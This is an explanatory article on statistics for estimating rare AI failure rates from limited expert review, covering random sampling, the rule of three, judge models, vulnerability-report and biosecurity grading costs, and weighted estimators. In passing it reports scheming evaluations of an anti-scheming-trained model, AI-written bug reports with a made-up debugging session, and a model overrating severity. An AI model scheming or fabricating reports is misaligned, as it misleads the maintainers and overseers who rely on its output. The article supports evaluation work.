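# Allocating scarce expert review across AI outputs when failures are rare

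## Why does random review break down when failures are rare?

In expert review of AI outputs, qualified people read what a model has produced and judge whether each output is acceptable. For example, a security engineer looks for vulnerabilities in generated code, and a biologist looks for advice that would help someone make a pathogen. Developers and outside evaluators rely on these verdicts when they state how often a model fails. But models write far more than experts can read, and a well-trained model may fail only once in a thousand outputs, or less often. Someone has to choose which outputs the experts see, then estimate the overall failure rate from a few hundred verdicts.

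The simplest way to choose which outputs to review is at random, which requires no theory about where failures lie. Random review works well for common failures, but rare ones require more reviews than most organisations could pay for. Surgeons, drug regulators and software testers faced this problem long before language models existed, and much of the statistics comes from them.

### Terms

The pool is the finite set of N generated outputs whose failure rate we want to estimate. An expert label is a qualified person's verdict on whether one output is a failure, and for now we assume every label is correct. The failure rate, p, is the share of outputs in the pool whose correct expert label is "failure". *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) uses a similar setup for monitoring deployed classifiers: a batch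 of N items, true labels available only on request, and a budget of n requests, with n far smaller than N.

The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, each of 90 risky prompts 100 times. The model failed 5.4% of the time when only harmful answers counted, and 19.5% when failures to refuse also counted. The measured rate is even more sensitive when failures are rare. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that conversations about psychosis or suicidal thinking are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

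A judge is a cheap automatic grader, usually a language model, that can score every output in the pool. Judges make mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a judge by its true positive rate, the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of acceptable outputs it flags.

Bias, variance and mean squared error describe the quality of an estimate. Suppose we repeatedly drew samples from the same pool of outputs and estimated the failure rate from each one. Bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the true rate, and a method is unbiased if this difference is zero. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, so it measures how much they scatter. Mean squared error is the average squared distance of the estimates from the true rate, and it equals the squared bias plus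 the variance. An unbiased method can still give a bad answer nearly every time if its estimates scatter widely around the true rate.

### Finding failures and counting them

People review outputs to find failures, so that they can study or repair them, or to estimate how many failures there are. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, drew this distinction for ordinary software. In debug testing, the tester probes a program wherever bugs seem likely. In operational testing, the tester runs the program on the mix of inputs it will meet in use and waits for failures to appear. Debug testing, they write, gives no technically defensible figure for the resulting reliability. It can also waste effort on bugs that rarely cause trouble in practice. Their analysis found that either approach can lead to better software, depending on the case.

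*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) similarly separates these tasks for autonomous machines, and connects estimating failure probability with acceptance and certification. AI developers now do both kinds of work. To search for failures that no existing test covers, OpenAI has had reasoning models read conversations for signs of misbehaviour, including signs that users missed. Separately, OpenAI checked how well the rate of undesirable behaviour in live use can be predicted from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 were off by a factor of roughly three on average, which gives some idea of the precision of current estimates.

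Reviewers who only want examples of failures should read the outputs where failures are most common. To estimate the failure rate, they also need to learn about the outputs where failures are rare, and to know each output's probability of being reviewed. Most of what follows is about estimating the rate.

### The running example

A model has produced a pool of 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures, so the failure rate p is 0.1%. The experts have time for 500 reviews. A judge has scored the whole pool and flagged 1,000 outputs as suspicious.

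| Group | Outputs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Unflagged | 99,000 | 20 | 0.02% |
| Whole pool | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

The people running the review know how large each group is but not how many failures it contains, which is what they are trying to learn.

This judge catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags only 920 of the 99,900 acceptable outputs, or 0.9%. Yet 92% of its flags are false alarms, because acceptable outputs far outnumber failures. Using the share of outputs flagged as the failure rate would give 1%, ten times the true rate of 0.1%.

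### What 500 random reviews yield

Suppose first that the experts ignore the judge and read 500 outputs drawn at random. Write 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable output. A single random label then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The estimate is the average of n such labels, and averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n:

variance = p(1 − p)/n

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of a miss. For rare events the size of the miss relative to the rate itself is more informative, since an error of 0.1 percentage points is trivial when the rate is 20% and ruinous when it is 0.1%. Dividing the standard error by p gives

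relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np))

When the true failure rate is p = 0.001 and experts review n = 500 randomly chosen outputs, the standard error of their estimated failure rate is about 1.41 times the true rate.

Suppose experts review 500 randomly chosen outputs and the true failure rate is 0.1%. The chance that they find no failures and estimate a rate of zero is 0.999^500, or about 61%. About 30% of the time they find exactly one failure and report 0.2%, twice the true rate. About 9% of the time they find two or more and report at least 0.4%. The estimate can never equal the true rate because it can only be a multiple of 0.2%. The method is still unbiased, because the zeros and overestimates average out to the true rate.

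Random review looks even worse when judged by mean squared error. For the random sample, the mean squared error is all variance and comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Always estimating zero, without reviewing anything, has no variance and a bias of 0.001, so its mean squared error is 1 × 10⁻⁶, half as large. Estimating zero has the lower error whenever the sample is expected to contain less than about one failure. A review of 500 outputs by experts ought to beat this estimate, which is worthless because it would be zero even if the pool were full of failures.

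More reviews help, slowly. Solving the formula for n shows how many labels a given precision requires:

n = (1 − p)/(p × r²)

where r is the relative standard error that one will accept. When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, and the number of labels grows as 1/p: failures ten times rarer need ten times the reviews. The table takes r = 20% and assumes a pool much larger than the sample.

| Failure rate | Failures expected in 500 reviews | Chance that 500 reviews find none | Reviews needed for a 20% relative standard error |
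|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | practically nil | 225 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.7% | 2,475 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 61% | 24,975 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 95% | 249,975 |

The running example would therefore take about 25,000 reviews, fifty times the budget. Because that is a quarter of the pool, never reviewing the same output twice lowers the requirement to about 20,000, which is still forty times the budget. The 20% standard is also fairly loose, since two standard errors on either side of a true rate of 0.1% run from 0.06% to 0.14%.

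When failures are rare, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures in the sample. Reducing that error to 20% therefore requires about 25 failures, however many acceptable outputs experts must read to find them. In a random review, experts spend nearly all their time confirming that acceptable outputs are acceptable.

The same arithmetic applies to current measurements. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compared direct counts at two sample sizes for 49 failure rates, mostly of code-writing models trained to avoid insecure habits. Large counts had shown that all 49 rates were above zero, but direct sampling with 1,024 labels per rate found no failures for 30 of them.

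### When the review finds nothing

In the running example the likeliest outcome is a clean sheet. It would be wrong to conclude that the failure rate is zero, but the result does rule out high rates. The usual way to say how high is to ask which failure rate would leave only a 5% chance of a clean sample. If the rate is p, then n random reviews all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the limit solves

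(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n random reviews find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without deaths or complications. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact limit, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error. Their example is a cancer drug that permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients given an added protective treatment had no hearing loss, one could conclude with 90% confidence that the treatment had brought the rate below 31%. They also warn against concluding that a treatment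 is harmless because a small trial had no adverse events.

For 500 clean reviews, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/500, or 0.6%. In a pool of 100,000, that allows for as many as 600 failures, six times the actual number. Treating this limit as an estimate can be misleading. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an overview of drug-safety practice, notes that regulatory guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make them look more common than they are.

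The rule also helps in planning. To claim a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, experts must review about 3,000 outputs without finding a failure. A model that fails once in 1,000 outputs would pass this test only about 5% of the time, and one that fails once in 4,000 would pass only about half the time.

The same reasoning applies to AI evaluations that report zero failures. Reichherzer and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues, who in 2025 saw no case of one type of misconduct in 2,800 runs of a model trained against scheming. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of that misconduct is about 0.11%. Zero counts are a bigger problem when comparing models. In the main example of Reichherzer and colleagues, a model must write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its timing. Two thousand attempts typically contain no failure,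 either before or after training for security. Both versions then have the same upper limit, 0.15%, so the results don't show whether the training helped. Settling the question took a few hundred thousand attempts in total. A short program could label those automatically, which isn't possible when an expert has to review each output.

The rule of three assumes that every output had the same chance of review. Samples that favour some outputs over others need different bounds.

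### Why generated outputs make the problem sharper

Unlike a medical trial, which is short of patients, an AI evaluation is short of experts, while the outputs they examine cost almost nothing to produce. Broadwater's tests used about 1,800 tokens, or word fragments, to generate one answer and have a judge grade it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation over more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Pools of this size are now routine, but a larger pool does not make the estimated failure rate more precise, because the pool size N does not appear in the variance, p(1 − p)/n. How much experts can learn from random review depends on how many outputs they read, and each reading takes a specialist's paid time.

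Even very low failure rates also matter when a model is widely used. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer will give one a day, on average, if people send it a million queries a day.

Language models also choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response. After 10,000 random answers per request, 74% had drawn at least one. An automatic judge labeled the answers, and with that many attempts, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged only 17.9%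 of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the increase unless they are much more common on Llama's answers. A test that takes one answer per prompt would miss nearly all of these failures.

Repeated answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, which matters when an estimate from a fixed pool is applied to future use. Within the pool, the formulas above still hold because the randomness they describe comes from choosing which outputs to review. Broadwater forecasts incidents by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries, and cautions that correlated outputs can make the stated uncertainty too small.

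Finally, open-ended text has no answer key. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes it as the lack of any easy, mechanical way to decide whether an output is correct, so someone has to redo the work or judge the output's meaning. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls the problem "especially acute" for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. Several answers to one request may be acceptable, and acceptability can depend on who is asking.

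Even a mechanical test can mislead once failures are rare enough. In one of the coding tasks that Reichherzer and colleagues used, two versions of a model failed a security test 13 times in 150,000 attempts. All 13 programs had loaded the untrusted file with the safe method, but a quirk of the test counted them as failures because they did not catch an error message.

Ballı ran into a larger fault of this kind. A misplaced length limit had cut many generated Turkish answers down to a few words, and on the damaged data, one judge did 32 percentage points worse in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and vanished once Ballı corrected the limit. Ballı found the mistake only by reading the raw text, and now advises researchers to read fifteen to twenty items per condition before they compute anything. That is enough to expose a fault that spoils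 a large share of the items, but it does not help with rare failures, because by the exact formula, twenty clean items are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

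## What does an expert review cost in biosecurity and code security?

In the running example, experts have time for 500 reviews, but how much work that is depends on the field. The reviews would take one person about six weeks at half an hour each, or about two years at a full working day each. Estimates from code security span this range. In biosecurity, the material is long and technical, and few people are both qualified to judge it and allowed to see it.

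### Checking a vulnerability report

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something it shouldn't. Language models now find many possible vulnerabilities and write a report on each, which someone then has to check. Here the outputs under review are the reports, and a failure is a report of a flaw that isn't real.

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for bugs, and six outside security firms check the findings. According to Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard (2026), the firms reproduce each issue, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity, and write up confirmed bugs for the software's maintainers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the same work, adds that reviewers check whether a fix already exists.

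To reproduce a flaw, the reviewer runs the software and tries to trigger the reported behaviour. Some reports fail at this step. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations. In his October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) analysed a worthless AI-written report. It cited a function that does not exist as the cause and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that never happened.

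A bug that reproduces may still not be a vulnerability, because an attacker may have no way to reach it or nothing to gain from it. Stenberg says AI tools are great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context, so many reports are polished and technically correct but wrong about the danger. To judge whether a bug is a vulnerability, a reviewer has to know how people use the software and which attacks its maintainers mean to guard against.

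Reviewers have to judge how severe a finding is as well as whether it is real. By May 2026, they had assessed 1,752 findings that the model Claude Mythos Preview rated as high or critical in severity. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. The model had overrated the severity of almost a third of the real findings.

Reviewers must also remove duplicates, which are becoming more common because many people run similar models on the same code. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that flaws are being rediscovered at a rising rate, which is partly why Anthropic will give maintainers less time before publishing them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, counts about 1,650 findings marked as duplicates by 2 November,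 up from two on 8 September. Anthropic updates its records in infrequent batches, so some of the increase may come from duplicates that arose earlier but had not yet been recorded.

### Hours and money

Stenberg estimates that investigating a report takes "hours to days per issue". Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. In February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports after receiving many worthless ones. The project has since begun receiving large numbers of reports again, now of much higher quality, and its maintainers have to investigate each one seriously. Better reports take longer to assess, which helps explain why improved AI tools have not reduced the maintainers' workload.

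Stenberg also quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time per finding, reviewing them all would cost $128,000. That is $36 to review each finding, at about $72 an hour, compared with 9 cents to generate it. The 30 minutes is an assumption, which Stenberg considers low. At four hours per finding, the review would cost about $1 million.

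Adding reviewers is also hard. Valsorda, a former head of security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from finding possible flaws to "assessing which ones are real". Valsorda adds that outsiders can't help much with this work unless the maintainers already trust them.

Anthropic's programme has the same bottleneck, even with six firms on contract. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic says it is limited by its human capacity to validate findings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the number of reviewed findings on the dashboard rose from 5,008 on 26 August to 6,376 on 2 November, or about 20 a day across all six firms. VulnCheck's figures show that the number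 of candidates grew by about 215 a day between 8 September and 2 November. At 20 reviews a day, the firms would need more than four years to clear the existing backlog, even if the models found nothing new.

After one of the firms reviews a finding, maintainers sometimes make their own assessment, and several have asked Anthropic to slow down. To get around the bottleneck, Anthropic has reported 3,225 findings to maintainers without the firms' check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. This moves the work of reviewing them from the firms to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

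### Why 94.2% describes only the reviewed findings

As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 of those (94.2%) as valid. This count appears to be the latest, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave the 2 November disclosure figures on 30 November.

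About 94% of the findings the firms reviewed were real, but the rate for all the candidates could be higher or lower. The programme gives priority to findings of high and critical severity, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample. A model may document its most serious findings more carefully, or it may exaggerate minor bugs into serious ones.

Without assumptions about the 31,590 findings that the firms have not reviewed, the counts allow only a very wide range. Let V be the number of valid findings among them. Then

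overall valid share = (6,009 + V)/37,966

The overall valid share is 15.8% if every unreviewed finding is invalid (V = 0) and 99.0% if every one is valid (V = 31,590), so the rate of false reports could be anywhere from 1.0% to 84.2%. Both extremes are implausible, since the same family of models produced the reviewed and unreviewed findings, but ruling them out requires either assuming how the two groups compare or reviewing some of the unreviewed findings.

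A modest number of reviews would be enough to estimate what share of the unreviewed findings are valid. If the firms drew 500 of them at random and 90% proved valid, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points. The firms would learn far more about the backlog from those 500 reviews than from the 6,376 already done, because the 500 would be a random sample.

Anthropic has itself extrapolated from reviewed findings to unreviewed ones. As of May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them and confirmed that severity for 62.4%. Anthropic applied this rate to all 6,202 and wrote that the model was on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities. This is safer than applying a rate for severe findings to minor ones, because the model had rated all 6,202 as severe, but it still assumes that the 1,752 were typical.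 Without that assumption, the number of severe vulnerabilities could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

The confirmed share has also risen by more than new reviews alone can explain. EconoTimes reported 4,576 valid findings out of 5,008 reviewed as of 26 August, or 91.4%. By 2 November, there were 1,433 more valid findings but only 1,368 more reviewed findings. Either some earlier verdicts changed, some rejected findings were removed from the count, or Anthropic changed how it counts.

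Anthropic counts real bugs as valid even if someone had already reported them or maintainers are unlikely to fix them, for example because they affect code that attackers can't normally reach. It cautions that the figure is only one proxy for impact and that the firms can make mistakes.

VulnCheck questions the 94.2% by pointing to OSS Scanner, a service launched in October through which Anthropic sends findings to maintainers without human review. Of 34 published reports on curl, the project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed nine. But the two figures measure different things, because the firms can count a harmless bug as valid while curl rejects it. Stenberg also describes curl as one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so it may have fewer serious flaws left than most software. The 34 reports are too narrow a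 sample to establish a failure rate for the whole programme, but they show how much that rate depends on whether reviewers count bugs or vulnerabilities.

Even among the reviewed findings, about 6% were false reports, a far higher failure rate than in the running example. The uncertainty here comes almost entirely from how the firms' reviews were chosen.

### Grading dangerous biology

A biosecurity reviewer typically judges whether a model's answer would help someone do dangerous laboratory work. Many such answers are protocols, which are step-by-step lab instructions. A protocol can look convincing and still fail because of one wrong or missing step, so the reviewer needs to understand the technique.

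RAND, an American research organisation, has published two studies on automating this work. In one, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on biological questions and on protocols for common laboratory techniques. They built an automatic grader because evaluations by human experts are often costly and slow. Early results suggested that the grader matched the experts, but the team called for a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions.

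The second study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared several ways of prompting a judge on datasets that included two from biology. The first of these two, BioTAQ, comes from the 2025 work and contains 48 questions with one model's answers. Each question has its own list of one to 22 points that a good answer should contain. Three biologists with doctorates graded the answers, and Dev and colleagues averaged their grades.

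The second dataset, TwistDNA, consists of transcripts from AI agents trying to obtain a DNA sequence through a supplier's online ordering system. Seven models made ten attempts each, and one of three doctoral biologists graded each of the 70 transcripts from 0 to 6. Such transcripts can run to tens of thousands of tokens. If a 30,000-token transcript were ordinary English, it would be about 22,000 words long and take about an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute, before any checking.

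Other evaluations need more experts. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, had 15 experts grade 942 answers from one model. Some had doctoral-level training in microbiology or a related field, while others knew biodefence or the covert operations of terrorists and states. The answers were long and open-ended, and there was no answer key. Each expert scored 200 to 400 answers on five scales, including accuracy, completeness and danger to the public. Those workloads imply three to six experts per answer, and at least 3,000 readings to evaluate one model.

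The grading tools can add to the work. Twelve of the experts used a database that showed all their items at once. They found it hard to navigate and had trouble reading long answers in it. The other three tried a prototype that showed one item at a time, but a fault made it skip some items, and all three eventually switched to the database.

Secrecy makes qualified graders even scarcer. RAND has not released BioTAQ or TwistDNA, because the material could help people do harm as well as research. It also withheld the grading instructions. Ackerman and colleagues did not name the model they tested, because it refused so few dangerous requests that the results might attract misuse. Evaluators who must protect their material can't post it on a crowdwork site, even if they could find suitable experts there.

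### What RAND's cost comparison measures

Dev and colleagues also estimated how much money an AI judge saves. Three research assistants, none with more than introductory college biology, each graded the 48 BioTAQ answers. Each took about four hours at $60 an hour, or $240 per grader, which comes to about five minutes and $5 per answer. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, graded the whole set in 16 seconds for about $0.16, making it about 900 times faster and 1,500 times cheaper than a single human grader.

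A similar comparison on school essays, with administrative assistants as the graders, found the same cost ratio. If human graders were paid the rate a popular crowdwork platform recommends, the judge would still be 400 times cheaper on BioTAQ. The judge's grades were about as close to the experts' as the research assistants' were. After adjusting for differences between graders, its average error was 1.5 percentage points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant.

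The estimate does not include a comparison with experts, and it leaves out the cost of the doctoral biologists' grades, which served as the answer key. Dev and colleagues point out that an evaluator without such a key would have to pay for one. We also can't work out the cost of an expert review from the $5 figure, because experts usually earn more than research assistants and may work faster or slower.

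The accuracy result is also weak evidence about rare failures. By the rule of three, a judge that made no serious mistakes on 48 randomly drawn answers could still make one on about 6% of answers. A judge that missed every failure in the running example would be wrong on only 0.1% of the pool. Measuring a judge's errors and correcting for them still requires expert labels.

Experts can save time by writing detailed grading guidance once and leaving a judge to apply it. The UK's AI Security Institute does this for tasks in which a model gives scientific instructions, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The alternative is to measure how much a model improves people's performance, which is slow and expensive. With written guidance, the amount of expert work per task is largely fixed, however many outputs the judge scores. But if the guidance omits a kind of failure, the judge may miss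 it in every output.

### A simple cost model

To plan a review, divide the pool into groups, such as flagged and unflagged outputs. Let n₁ be the number of reviews in the first group and c₁ the cost of each, with n₂ and c₂ for the second group, and so on. If the judge scores all N outputs in the pool at a cost of j each, the total cost is

C = n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + … + Nj

If several experts read each output, the cost per review includes all of their time. With three experts per output, 500 reviews require 1,500 readings.

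Dev and colleagues paid about a third of a cent per answer for BioTAQ. At that price, judging all 100,000 outputs in the running example would cost about $330. If the outputs were agent transcripts 20 times as long as those answers, the cost would be closer to $6,700, which is still small compared with most expert budgets.

The table shows what the experts would cost for three of the earlier sample sizes, at the $72 an hour implied by Contrast Security's estimate. The half-hour figure is Contrast Security's assumption, while four hours fits Stenberg's account better.

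| Purpose of the random review | Reviews | At 30 minutes each | At 4 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget in the running example | 500 | $18,000 | $144,000 |
| Claiming a rate below 0.1%, if no failures appear | 3,000 | $108,000 | $864,000 |
| Estimating a 0.1% rate to within a 20% relative standard error | 20,000 | $720,000 | $5.8 million |

At four hours per output, the largest of these reviews would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person. When the outputs are short, scoring all of them with a judge costs less than a dozen half-hour expert reviews, so it pays for itself even if it makes the experts' reviews only slightly more informative.

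Costs can also differ between groups, which affects how best to divide the reviews. If flagged outputs took four hours each and unflagged ones half an hour, $18,000 would buy 500 unflagged reviews or 62 flagged ones. Flagged outputs could also be quicker to review, because a reviewer can confirm a flaw in generated code with one working demonstration but has to examine all of the code to rule out flaws. The running example assumes that every review costs the same, so its budget covers 500 reviews however the experts divide them.

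## Why not review only the outputs that look worst?

In the running example, an expert finds about one failure in every 12 or 13 flagged outputs, but would have to read nearly 5,000 unflagged outputs to find one. Spending all 500 reviews on the flagged group would therefore find more failures, but it would not measure the overall failure rate, because reviewing flagged outputs, however many, can't show how often unflagged ones fail.

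### The missing 20 failures

Suppose the experts review 500 outputs, all from the flagged group, and find about 40 failures. That is a rate of 8%, which is 80 times the model's overall failure rate. Scaling the 40 failures up to the whole flagged group gives 80. If the analyst then assumes that the unflagged outputs are clean, the estimate is 80 failures per 100,000 outputs, which is still below the true figure of 100.

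The shortfall is a selection bias, an error that arises because an output's chance of being reviewed is related to whether it is a failure. Reading all 1,000 flagged outputs would not remove it, because that would only establish that the flagged group contains exactly 80 failures. The experts' verdicts would be the same whether the unflagged group contained no failures or 2,000, so they can't be used to estimate that number.

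Selection can also push an error estimate up. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) points out that evaluators who label the items a model is least sure about will probably overstate its error, because those items tend to be harder than average. The paper corrects for this by weighting the items with a formula called the LURE estimator.

### Counting each failure by its inclusion probability

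Survey statisticians worked out the repair in the middle of the last century. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the estimator that now carries their names. Write yᵢ = 1 if output i is a failure and 0 if it is acceptable, and let πᵢ be its inclusion probability, the known chance that an expert reviews it. The estimated number of failures in the pool is

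F̂ = sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the reviewed outputs

and dividing by N gives the estimated failure rate. The factor 1/πᵢ is the output's weight. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, describe a weight as the number of units in the population that one sampled unit represents. If an output had a one-in-four chance of review, it stands for itself and three others that the experts did not read.

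The proof that this estimator is unbiased takes a few lines. Let δᵢ = 1 if the experts review output i and 0 if they don't. The estimate is then a sum over the whole pool:

F̂ = Σ δᵢyᵢ/πᵢ

The outputs and their inclusion probabilities are fixed, so only δᵢ varies from one sample to the next, and its average is πᵢ. The average of the estimate is therefore

E[F̂] = Σ πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = Σ yᵢ

which is the true number of failures. The proof assumes nothing about the judge. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier but leaves it correct on average.

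Weighting each reviewed output by the inverse of its inclusion probability (the chance that it is selected and reviewed) works only if we know that probability. If reviewers skip half of the long outputs sent to them without recording it, the real inclusion probability of a long output is half the recorded one, and failures in long outputs count for half of what they should. Choosing outputs by hunch is worse, because there is no probability to record.

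The other requirement is that no inclusion probability is zero. An output that can't enter the sample can't contribute to the sum, and reviewing only flagged outputs excludes 99,000 of them. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on simulation methods, that strictly only the outputs with a nonzero value need a chance of selection. Here those are the failures, but we don't know which outputs they are, so it is safest to give every output some chance.

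Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, applied this estimator to image classifiers under the same requirement. The estimator is unbiased, so the goal in choosing a sampling plan is to keep the estimator's variance small.

### An even split of the 500 reviews

Suppose the experts review 250 outputs drawn at random from each group. A flagged output has a 250/1,000 chance of being reviewed, so its weight is 4. An unflagged output has a 250/99,000 chance, so its weight is 396.

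In a typical sample, the experts find about 20 flagged failures, which count as 80, and an average of only 0.05 unflagged failures. In about 95% of samples they find no unflagged failures and report roughly 80 failures in total, the same figure they would get by reviewing only flagged outputs. In most of the other samples they find one, which adds 396, so they report around 476 failures. The true number is 100, which is also the average estimate over all samples, but almost no single sample gives an estimate close to it.

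The variance formula for random review extends to groups. If a group has N₁ outputs, F₁ failures and n₁ reviews, the variance of its estimated number of failures is

F₁(N₁ − F₁)/n₁

For the flagged group this is 80 × 920/250, or about 294. For the unflagged group it is 20 × 98,980/250, or about 7,918. The square root of the total is about 91 failures, so the standard error is 0.091 percentage points, down from 0.141 for 500 purely random reviews. Matching that precision at random would take about 1,200 reviews. (These figures treat each draw as independent. Never reviewing the same output twice lowers the 0.091 only to 0.090.)

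The 20 failures that the judge missed account for 96% of the remaining variance. The reviewers usually can't see this, because when they find no unflagged failures, the standard formula estimates the variance among unflagged outputs as zero and gives a standard error of about 0.017 points instead of 0.091. *Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) reports an extreme form of this in small test samples, where the confidence interval shrank to a single point when a sample contained no errors.

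### Draws with replacement

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator works for any plan with known inclusion probabilities, but those probabilities can be awkward to calculate when each output has its own chance of selection. It is often easier to make n independent draws from the whole pool, allowing repeats. Let qᵢ be the chance that any one draw picks output i, with the qᵢ adding up to 1. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is

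F̂ = (1/n) × sum of yᵢ/qᵢ over the n draws

Each draw gives an unbiased estimate of Σ yᵢ, because that is the average of yᵢ/qᵢ over the chances qᵢ. A failure now counts as 1/(nqᵢ) each time we draw it. When nqᵢ is small, this is close to the Horvitz-Thompson weight, which is one divided by the output's chance of appearing at least once, 1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ ≈ nqᵢ.

Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a course lesson, compares the two estimators on three farms that produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat. The surveyor draws twice, picking the farms with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 each time. Averaged over every possible pair of draws, both estimators give the correct total of 42, but the variance is 34.7 for Hansen-Hurwitz and 146.5 for Horvitz-Thompson. The probabilities are roughly proportional to the harvests, so y/q is similar for every farm and the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate varies little.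 Horvitz-Thompson counts a farm only once even if both draws pick it, which makes its estimate vary more.

Sampling with replacement can draw the same output more than once, and reading it again wastes the expert's time. In 250 draws from the 1,000 flagged outputs, only about 221 different outputs would come up. Sawade and colleagues suggest reusing the earlier verdict when an output is drawn again and continuing to draw until the review budget is used up.

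### Which probabilities are best?

Importance sampling means drawing likely failures more often than their share of the pool and correcting for this with weights. The even split is a crude version of it. If a judge scores each output individually, a finer version can use a separate qᵢ for every output. Hansen and Hurwitz (1949), in *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling*, looked for the probabilities that minimise the variance at a fixed cost, and Sawade and colleagues later derived the best ones for testing a predictive model.

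Let ℓᵢ be the loss from output i. In our case the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, but it could also grade failures by severity. Writing L for the total loss in the pool, the variance of the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate is

(1/n) × (Σ ℓᵢ²/qᵢ − L²)

Only the first term depends on how we sample. We don't know ℓᵢ before the review, so we replace its square with its expected value mᵢ, given everything known about the output. The task is then to minimise Σ mᵢ/qᵢ while keeping Σ qᵢ = 1. With a Lagrange multiplier β for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero gives

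−mᵢ/qᵢ² + β = 0, so qᵢ = √(mᵢ/β)

The best probability of sampling an output for review is therefore proportional to the square root of its expected squared loss. For pass-or-fail labels, the expected squared loss is the probability that the output fails.

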